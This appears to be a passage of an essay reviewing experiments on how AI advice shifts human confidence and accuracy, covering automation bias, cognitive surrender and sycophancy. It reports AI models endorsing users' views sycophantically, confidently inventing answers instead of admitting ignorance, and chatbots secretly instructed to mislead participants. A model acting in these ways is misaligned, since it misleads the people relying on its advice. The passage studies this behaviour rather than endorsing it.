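Her agency could instead warn her that the AI is overconfident, but a warning can make people discount its advice too much. In a second experiment with the city photographs, Li and colleagues told 126 new participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right. They also gave them immediate feedback during practice and a summary of the AI's performance. Of the people with the overconfident AI, 74% recognised the problem, compared with 26% of those without this help.

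But these participants also lost trust in the AI's answers and rejected more of its good advice, so they did not end up significantly more accurate. The AI was still right 70% of the time. They needed to treat its stated 80% confidence as 70%, but many seem to have concluded that it was a bad advisor.

In national security, the outcomes officials see can mislead them about an AI's accuracy. Suppose an AI warns of an attack, the government reinforces its border, and the rival backs down. The warning looks like a false alarm, although it may have been right. If a forecast concerns a covert operation, the analyst who used it may not have clearance to learn the result.

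The outcomes a decision-maker is most likely to hear about are public failures. Until one occurs, she has little reason to doubt the AI's stated confidence, particularly if she no longer checks its work. The experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* suggest that she may then stop using the AI altogether, even if its full record would justify giving its advice only slightly less weight.

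## When people stop checking the machine

An official who gives an AI advisor's forecast a lot of weight can still catch its mistakes by comparing it with other evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to skip that comparison and so act on wrong outputs or miss problems the machine does not flag.

### Errors of commission and omission

Someone who acts on a system's wrong output makes an error of commission, while someone who overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm makes an error of omission. Suppose an AI system searches satellite images for missile launchers. If it labels a fuel truck as a launcher and an analyst reports it without checking a sharper image on file that would have shown the mistake, she makes an error of commission. If the system flags nothing at another base and she never opens the images, in which launchers are plainly visible, she makes an error of omission.

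Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In experiments on flying and monitoring tasks, people made both errors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later attributed over-reliance to how people divide limited attention, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts.

Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both led to deaths in war. In 2003, Patriot air defence missiles killed three people in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to errors in automated aircraft identification and partly to a practice of defaulting to automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the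 ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

### When following the machine is reasonable

An operator who follows a machine's wrong answer is not necessarily showing automation bias. Suppose a system identifies aircraft as friendly or hostile with 95% accuracy, and an operator working alone is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in about 23 of every 100 cases, and the system will be right in 19 of those. An operator with no other information should follow the system every time. She will give up four right answers and correct 19 wrong ones. A researcher who counted only the four would wrongly call her biased.

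When a person can check a machine's output, whether she should depends on how long the check takes and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches every error. If one output in 20 is wrong, she spends an average of 20 minutes for each error she catches. That may be too long if the error would send a spare part to the wrong base, but it is well worth it to avoid shooting down an airliner. She shows automation bias if she skips a check that the stakes clearly justify.

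Automation bias differs from giving advice a high weight, which is often the most accurate thing to do, and from overconfidence in oneself. A nervous recruit may follow every output because he doubts his own judgment. If a user never checks a 70%-accurate system but says she is 70% sure of its answers, her confidence matches its accuracy, but she still accepts errors she could have caught. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the ideal as telling correct from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

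The measured rate of automation bias also depends on whether researchers divide by all readings or only by those the AI got wrong. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted its error, under a strict definition, in 12. That is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of the AI's mistakes. The first figure would fall if the AI became more accurate, even if the pathologists checked its work no more carefully.

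### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice in a military task, surveying roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden.

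In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was correct. They also told participants either that the advisor had been extensively tested and trained or that its testing and training were still under way.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The measure of background combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it, and experience of using it or programming. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge trust AI too readily, while those with more learn its limits.

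These rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they do not measure automation bias directly. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing loses nothing by adopting the answer of a system she believes experts have tested. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

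### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they looked at the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

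| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (easier rounds, adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when told the advisor was fully tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when told testing was still under way | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain this, and the cadets did know more about AI. But they were also much better at identifying aircraft, and someone who recognizes an aircraft can reject bad advice about it without knowing anything about AI. The difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, and many more people began using AI in that time.

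The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they thought the advisor was fully tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond sensibly to what they had been told. But the advice was equally likely to be right however the advisor was described. An agency that calls its AI advisor "extensively tested" may therefore lead officers to follow its advice more often, whether or not the testing has made it more accurate.

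Both groups responded to the AI much as they did to the human analyst. Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medical experiments can compare a clinician's answer with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

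| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with misleading suggestions. The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals, because the simulated system made far more errors than those in clinical use and no patient's care depended on the answers.

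Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when the AI marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable in both cases.

Training in AI does not reliably prevent these errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors whose recommendations contained no planted errors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those offered deliberately flawed recommendations in three of the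 cases scored 73.3%.

After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial cannot show whether the course reduced the harm, because all the doctors were trained, or whether flawed advice was worse than none, because no group worked without AI.

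Sometimes people check the advice and are still misled. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

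The numbers are small, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder in other ways. But the AI had selected the sources, so reading them was not an independent check. An intelligence analyst who reads only the reports an AI advisor cites has the same problem, because she won't see the ones that contradict it.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to AI or to a human expert. Explanations do not reliably prevent such errors. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the system gave visual explanations.

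### When the system flags nothing

Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no wrong output to question. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The study was small, and its cases were chosen to include many AI errors.

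People can reasonably be less suspicious when a good system flags nothing. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients have cancer and a system flags nine of them, with no false alarms. Among the other 991 patients, the risk has fallen from 1% to about 0.1%. But if the doctor stops looking at their scans, nobody will find the tenth cancer. An agency that uses AI to watch for signs of attack could miss one in the same way, especially if it is unlike those the system was built to detect.

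The benefits of AI may still outweigh such errors. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists using AI missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it, so they found 23 fewer overall. They also correctly cleared 71 more healthy women. In this sample, the AI did more harm than good only if a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Half of the sample had cancer, but cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening, so false alarms would count for more there.

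A large Swedish trial called MASAI provides better evidence about ordinary screening. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that emerged between screenings, which would include those the readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it). If radiologists overlooked some cancers because the AI had not flagged them, the extra cancers they found outnumbered those they overlooked.

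### Whether experts ignore good advice more often

Experts may do more harm by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which experts tended to rely on AI too little and novices too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance overall.

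The best evidence from everyday practice for this objection comes from a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an AI system that reviewed their notes. An expert panel examined 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57%. The panel judged 72% of their decisions about the advice unjustified.

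The system improved clinical notes and treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the system and 2.0% without it. The adjusted estimate favoured the AI, but the trial could not rule out a small benefit or no benefit. Ignored advice may have limited the gains, although many primary care outcomes depend on what happens after the patient leaves the clinic.

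The West Point study seems to support the objection too. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of the easier trials and followed wrong advice in only 4%. But they appear to have counted every unchanged answer as a rejection, even when the cadet already agreed with the AI. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so the 44% would mean cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. Cadets had got 77% of the practice rounds right, so most of these "rejections" were probably right answers they had no reason to change.

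The experiment by Chanda and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. The physicians failed to adopt the AI's right answer 61 times, and gave up their own right answer when the AI was wrong 17 times. The first mistake was more common mainly because the AI gave more good advice than bad, so the physicians had 171 chances to make it and 48 to make the second. They made the two mistakes at almost the same rate, 36% and 35%.

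AI raised these physicians' accuracy from 71% to 83%, as 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right ones became wrong. Whether the same pattern would help a government depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose an AI recommends military strikes, and officials wrongly reject 61 recommendations and wrongly accept 17. If a strike requires 85% confidence that it is justified, each mistaken strike is as bad as 5.67 missed opportunities, so the 17 mistaken strikes would do as much harm as 96 missed ones.

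Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice also affect overconfidence differently. An overconfident official who rejects a sound forecast stays as overconfident as she was, but if she accepts a wrong forecast without checking it, she may adopt a new error and become surer of it.

### What makes people check

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

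This is a problem for intelligence analysis, where a forecast can take hours to verify. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more with finding cancers than with open-ended diagnosis because a doctor can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it. No trial has tested that explanation directly. If it is right, a forecast that a ceasefire has a 70% chance of holding is more like the diagnosis than the marked spot. Some interfaces try to make users do the extra reasoning, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

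Time pressure may make uncaught errors worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and the AI's advice led them to correct a mistake in another 29. The 7% rate was almost the same under time pressure, but the errors were larger. These were simple comparisons in a small sample, so the effect of time pressure is uncertain.

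A more accurate system can also discourage checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade cuts an AI's error rate from 10% to 5%, but its users, now more trusting, catch only 40% of the errors instead of 80%. Uncaught errors would rise from 2% of outputs to 3%.

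People who rely on AI may also become less able to check it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who search the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the decline.

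Managers cannot reliably identify who is checking the machine by asking users how much they trust it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Agencies would learn more by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many their analysts catch.

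Accountability can encourage people to check an AI's advice if they have to answer for wrongly rejecting it as well as for wrongly following it. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or disregarding a correct one. If an agency investigates analysts only when they wrongly override the AI, the safest course for their careers is to stop overriding it. Analysts who are investigated only for following its bad advice have a reason to ignore its good advice too.

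## How AI advice can raise confidence more than accuracy

The argument that AI advice amplifies overconfidence rests on three claims. Language models give fluent answers to almost any question. Having an answer makes people feel they know enough to commit to a decision. They then treat the answer's detail, and its agreement with what they already thought, as evidence that it is right. If these claims are true, AI advice will make people more confident whether or not it makes them more accurate. Failing to check the advice may lead an official to adopt its mistakes, but that alone does not make her more confident.

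### Fewer answers of "I don't know"

People who don't know enough to answer a question can avoid overconfidence by declining to answer, which researchers call suspension of judgment. Intelligence reports can do the same by using the word "possible" as Kent intended. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to suspend judgment.

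In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know". Some also had access to answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the model got wrong because, if its advice had been good, taking it would have been sensible.

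One question was about the vehicle that a character named Monica drives in the comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, which is a 2008 Toyota Aygo. Step 3.5 Flash answered that it was a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car suited her practical, resourceful character. Stronger models were often right on the other questions but got this one wrong too. GPT-5.5 answered that she rides a scooter, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a 2016 Toyota Auris, citing a database of cars in films, and neither admitted that it didn't know.

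In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 3%. In another, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, and the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%. The effect therefore does not depend on people choosing to seek help.

In a further experiment, 812 people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Half of them earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

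| | Declined to answer | Right answers | Average confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 29.6 | About 2 points |
| AI, no payment | 1% | 10% | 75.9 | About 66 points |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 37.7 | About 5 points |
| AI, payment | 2% | 17% | 73.5 | About 57 points |

If the confidence ratings are read as probabilities, people working alone were close to calibrated, while people with AI were severely overconfident. People with AI answered more questions than people working alone but got fewer right, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge, and some of them must have given up answers they would have got right alone.

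Payment helped a little. People with AI consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. But at these rates, answering made money on average only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Over the six questions, people without AI lost about 8 cents on average and people with AI lost about 38 cents, so both groups would have done better by declining every question. In a later experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the payment before each question. People with AI then declined 8% of the questions, compared with 2% when no money was at stake. With the same reminders, people without AI declined 41%.

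### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied whether the AI's advice was right, so their results show the effects of both good and bad advice. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Their participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

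In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

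People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, or about 51% overall. Their average confidence was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Access to the AI raised accuracy by about 5 points and confidence by nearly 12, which widened the gap between them from 19.5 points to about 26.

The 80% figure overstates the harm. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to give to the puzzle, so many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone accepted it without scrutiny, since they may have read the explanation and found it convincing.

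In the third experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after every puzzle. Their ratings averaged 82% when they had access to the AI and 78% on a single puzzle without it. Their confidence was about the same whether the AI's answer was right or wrong.

More confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be right. Each extra 10 points of confidence multiplied the odds of being right by 1.22, so the odds were about 1.8 times as high at 90% confidence as at 60%. For a well-calibrated person, they would have been six times as high, rising from 1.5 to 1 at 60% to 9 to 1 at 90%.

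Some of these participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and accepted right advice slightly more often. This suggests they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of advice in general. Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so the effects of the two cannot be separated, but officials can seldom count on immediate feedback.

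Time pressure made people depend heavily on the quality of the advice. In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle solved 33% of the puzzles they faced without AI. Those who used the AI at least twice solved 71% when its advice was right and 12% when it was wrong.

### Detailed plans with a missing step

AI answers are often longer and more detailed than what people would write themselves, and readers may take the detail as a sign of quality. In the first of two experiments in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 200 people planned four events, such as a staff retreat or a camping trip. They could ask for a ChatGPT plan from which the researchers had secretly removed an important step.

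People asked for the plan 81% of the time, and more than half of their own plans then closely matched it. The advice made plans more complete overall. They contained 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% when people declined the advice. But it also made people more likely to miss the step it left out, which appeared in only 15% of the plans written with advice, compared with 30% of those written without it.

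Calibration was also worse among people who asked for advice. The more confident they had been in their planning ability, the less complete their plans were. People who declined advice showed no such pattern. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would see the advice. In that experiment, more confident people wrote more complete plans, and seeing the advice did not significantly change this relationship.

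The paper attributes the difference to people's own decisions to rely on AI, but the first result has a simpler explanation. People rated their confidence before they saw any advice, so the advice cannot have changed those ratings. The AI's plan was more complete than what most people wrote alone, and confident people copied less of it, so their plans scored lower. Calibration here means only how well confidence tracked quality. The ratings ran from 1 to 7, so they cannot be used to calculate a confidence gap.

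The paper's evidence that seeing advice raised people's confidence in themselves is weak. In the second experiment, people who saw the advice were on average no more confident afterwards than those who planned alone. The advice seems to have made people who began unsure more confident and people who began sure less confident. It had no detectable effect on confidence in planning a later event without AI. The paper cites stronger evidence from Fernandes and colleagues, who found that people became overconfident in their own performance when they relied on AI for logic problems.

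### Executives and Nvidia's share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives looked at recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and predicted the price a month later. Half could then question ChatGPT, while the other half discussed the stock with one another.

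The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. The proposed explanation, according to Ethical Psychology's summary (2025), is that ChatGPT's authoritative voice and detailed answers reassured the executives, with no sceptical colleague to challenge them.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT left executives more confident than discussion with peers did, because that comparison does not depend on what happened to the share price. We can learn little from it about calibration, though, because every forecast was judged against a single price, and the optimists would have been more accurate if Nvidia's shares had soared that month.

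Suppose 300 executives each give nearly the same range for the price and are 80% sure that it will fall inside. Even if they are perfectly calibrated, they will all miss together in about one month out of five. A researcher who saw only one month would conclude that they were wildly overconfident if they missed and too cautious if they didn't. 300 forecasts of one price therefore measure calibration little better than a single forecast does.

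Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, ran a much better test of the model itself. They gave GPT-4 up to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed stock and asked it to predict the next month's return, with a range that had an 80% chance of containing it. They did this for 10,000 combinations of stock and month, drawn from 100 months between 1926 and 2023. Because stocks tend to rise and fall together, this amounts to far more than one independent test but fewer than 10,000.

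The ranges contained the actual return 76.9% of the time, so GPT-4 was only slightly overconfident and much better calibrated than the executives in an earlier survey. But it was too optimistic, predicting an average monthly return of 2.2% when the actual average was 1.15%. In a separate test, it expected recent winners to keep winning, although their returns tended to reverse. An executive who adopted forecasts like these might become too optimistic about Nvidia but less overconfident. If ChatGPT made the executives overconfident, the way they read its answers may have mattered more than any false precision in its forecasts.

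### Sycophancy and certainty

An AI advisor can also make people more confident through sycophancy, the tendency to support what a user already thinks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI grew more convinced that they were in the right and rated its responses as more trustworthy, Stanford (2026) reports.

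Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent than before. Neither result measures a confidence gap, because political opinions have no outcome to score certainty against, and thinking highly of one's own intelligence is different from being too certain about a particular judgment.

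*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how an AI's agreement could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose an analyst thinks troop movements are equally likely to be an exercise or preparation for an attack. She tells an AI advisor that she suspects an attack, and it shows her three reports that fit. If she had come across each report by chance, and each was twice as likely to appear before an attack as during an exercise, the three together would raise the odds of an attack to 8 to 1, or 89%. But if the AI searched for reports that fit her suspicion, and could have found three in either case, they aren't evidence of an attack, and the probability should stay at 50%. If she treats the selected reports as a random sample, she will be 89% confident even though the rest of her reasoning is correct.

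An AI advisor that gives people evidence for what they already believe would leave a group much more certain but no more accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 analysts suspect an attack and 40 suspect an exercise. After consulting the advisor, each becomes almost sure of her initial view. The group is still split 60 to 40, so at least 40 analysts are now almost sure of something false.

Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them further examples. Someone who guesses "each number goes up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel she is right, although the example fits both rules.

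29.5% of participants found the rule when the examples were random sets of even numbers. Among participants who used an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found it, and confidence rose about as much as it did among those whose chatbots were instructed to be agreeable. Agreement doesn't fully explain the low success rate, since only 14.1% found the rule when the chatbot deliberately chose examples that contradicted their guesses.

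The main evidence against this account comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people were given a selection from 30 tasks, such as forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI made 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the AI than similar people who had no AI. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the AI to move them further apart.

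A more sycophantic version of the AI weakened this effect but still did not push people further apart than they were without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. They also note that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with an anti-sycophantic one, not with having no AI, and that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. The evidence that sycophancy distorts people's views is therefore strongest for models that researchers have instructed to be sycophantic.

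But two people's views can converge while each person becomes more confident in the view they now share. On tasks with a right answer, the AI in this experiment improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made people more confident that they had made the best decision. These results don't establish whether confidence or accuracy rose more, so the gap between them could have widened or narrowed.

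### When the advice is usually right

The most serious objection to the experiments with films and puzzles is that researchers arranged for the advice to be wrong. A good advisor is right most of the time, so it helps when fewer people say "I don't know" after hearing its advice. Under the payments Marcoccia and colleagues offered, people should have taken any advice that was right more than half the time. The researchers did not test whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much as wrong advice does.

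The first experiment by Shaw and Nave allows a rough estimate of how often an advisor must be right to narrow the confidence gap, assuming that average confidence would stay at 77% regardless of the advisor's accuracy. This assumption is plausible over the range they tested, since people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

| Share of advice that is right | Users' accuracy | Users' confidence | Confidence gap |
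|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% | 65.3% | 19.5 points |
| 0% | 31.5% | 77.0% | 45.5 points |
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 51.3% | 77.0% | 25.7 points |
| 66% | 57.6% | 77.0% | 19.4 points |
| 90% | 67.1% | 77.0% | 9.9 points |

On these figures, advice amplifies overconfidence if it is right less than about two thirds of the time and corrects it if it is right more often. The same calculation for the third experiment gives a threshold of about 54%. People might become surer of an advisor that was nearly always right, but their confidence would have to reach about 87% before an advisor that was right 90% of the time increased their overconfidence.

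The dividing line would differ for other tasks and would be higher for people who are more accurate on their own. Some advisors may well fall below it. The five models Nel tested, which had no access to news, answered 64% to 69% of forecasting questions correctly, and their users might do nearly as well alone.

Models newer than GPT-4o and Step 3.5 Flash would make fewer mistakes, but this affects how often people receive a wrong answer more than how they respond to one. Most of these experiments fixed the answers in advance, so the results measure people's reactions rather than the model's ability. A newer model could change those reactions if it admitted ignorance more often. When asked what animal decorates the pirates' ship in the Asterix stories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied that it varied from book to book and asked which one the user meant.

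It is less clear whether professionals would react as these participants did. Few people care about the colour of a cartoon turtle, and losing 10 cents matters far less than losing a reputation. Small payments restored some caution, and larger stakes might restore more. The national security professionals in the experiment by Logg and colleagues gave advice little weight, and the Canadian analysts, who had to defend their forecasts to managers, were underconfident. However, the executives, the only professional group in the experiments described here, did become more confident.

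Even a very good advisor can leave its users overconfident in its less reliable answers if they are equally sure of all of them, as people nearly were in the third puzzle experiment. Suppose an advisor is right on 90% of routine questions and 60% of questions about crises, and one question in ten concerns a crisis, so it is right 87% of the time overall. An official who adopts every answer with 87% confidence is well calibrated on average, but in crises her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 27 points. If her government acts whenever she is more than 85% confident, it will act on all the advisor's answers about crises, and 40% of them will be wrong.

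## How AI advice can bring confidence back into line

AI advice can correct overconfidence if the advisor is well calibrated and tells users something that should change their minds, and if users then move toward its forecast and become less confident in the judgments most likely to be wrong. The best systems already forecast about as well as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, although Nel concludes that language models are worse at judging how sure to be than at forecasting. Researchers know less about what happens when people use these systems.

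### What an advisor can tell people

People who concentrate on the details of a case often neglect the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. Suppose an official sees signs that are four times as likely before a coup as at other times, and puts the chance of a coup at 80%. That is right only if the chance was 50% before the signs appeared. An AI advisor could tell her that the base rate in comparable countries is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The signs multiply those odds by four, to 4 to 9, which is a chance of about 31%.

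If the base rate were 60%, the same signs would justify an estimate of 86%, and she would have been too cautious. A base rate can therefore correct both overconfidence and excess caution, which a general warning to be less certain cannot do.

AI systems can find this kind of information quickly. Astral Codex Ten was assessing a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and $8 to produce an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources and noting that 50 years of vaccine efforts had failed. A rival company's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but they would give a donor who had read only the project's own plans a reason to be cautious.

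An advisor can also suggest explanations the user has not considered, but these may not improve her forecast. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of AI forecasts about new ventures, cites experiments by Kanis and colleagues in which language models changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic decision. The participants' predictions did not necessarily become more accurate, particularly when they had little time.

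### An assistant designed to be overconfident

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six numbers, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). They randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots, which the person had to consult at least once.

One chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster by starting from base rates and stating its uncertainty. Another ran on the same model, with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

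| Assistant | Average error | Average error without the bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

The errors are distances from the true answer, scaled so that the six questions are comparable. Compared with the control group, people's errors were 24% smaller with the superforecasting assistant and 28% smaller with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. Schoenegger and colleagues' 2025 journal version gives the same figures.

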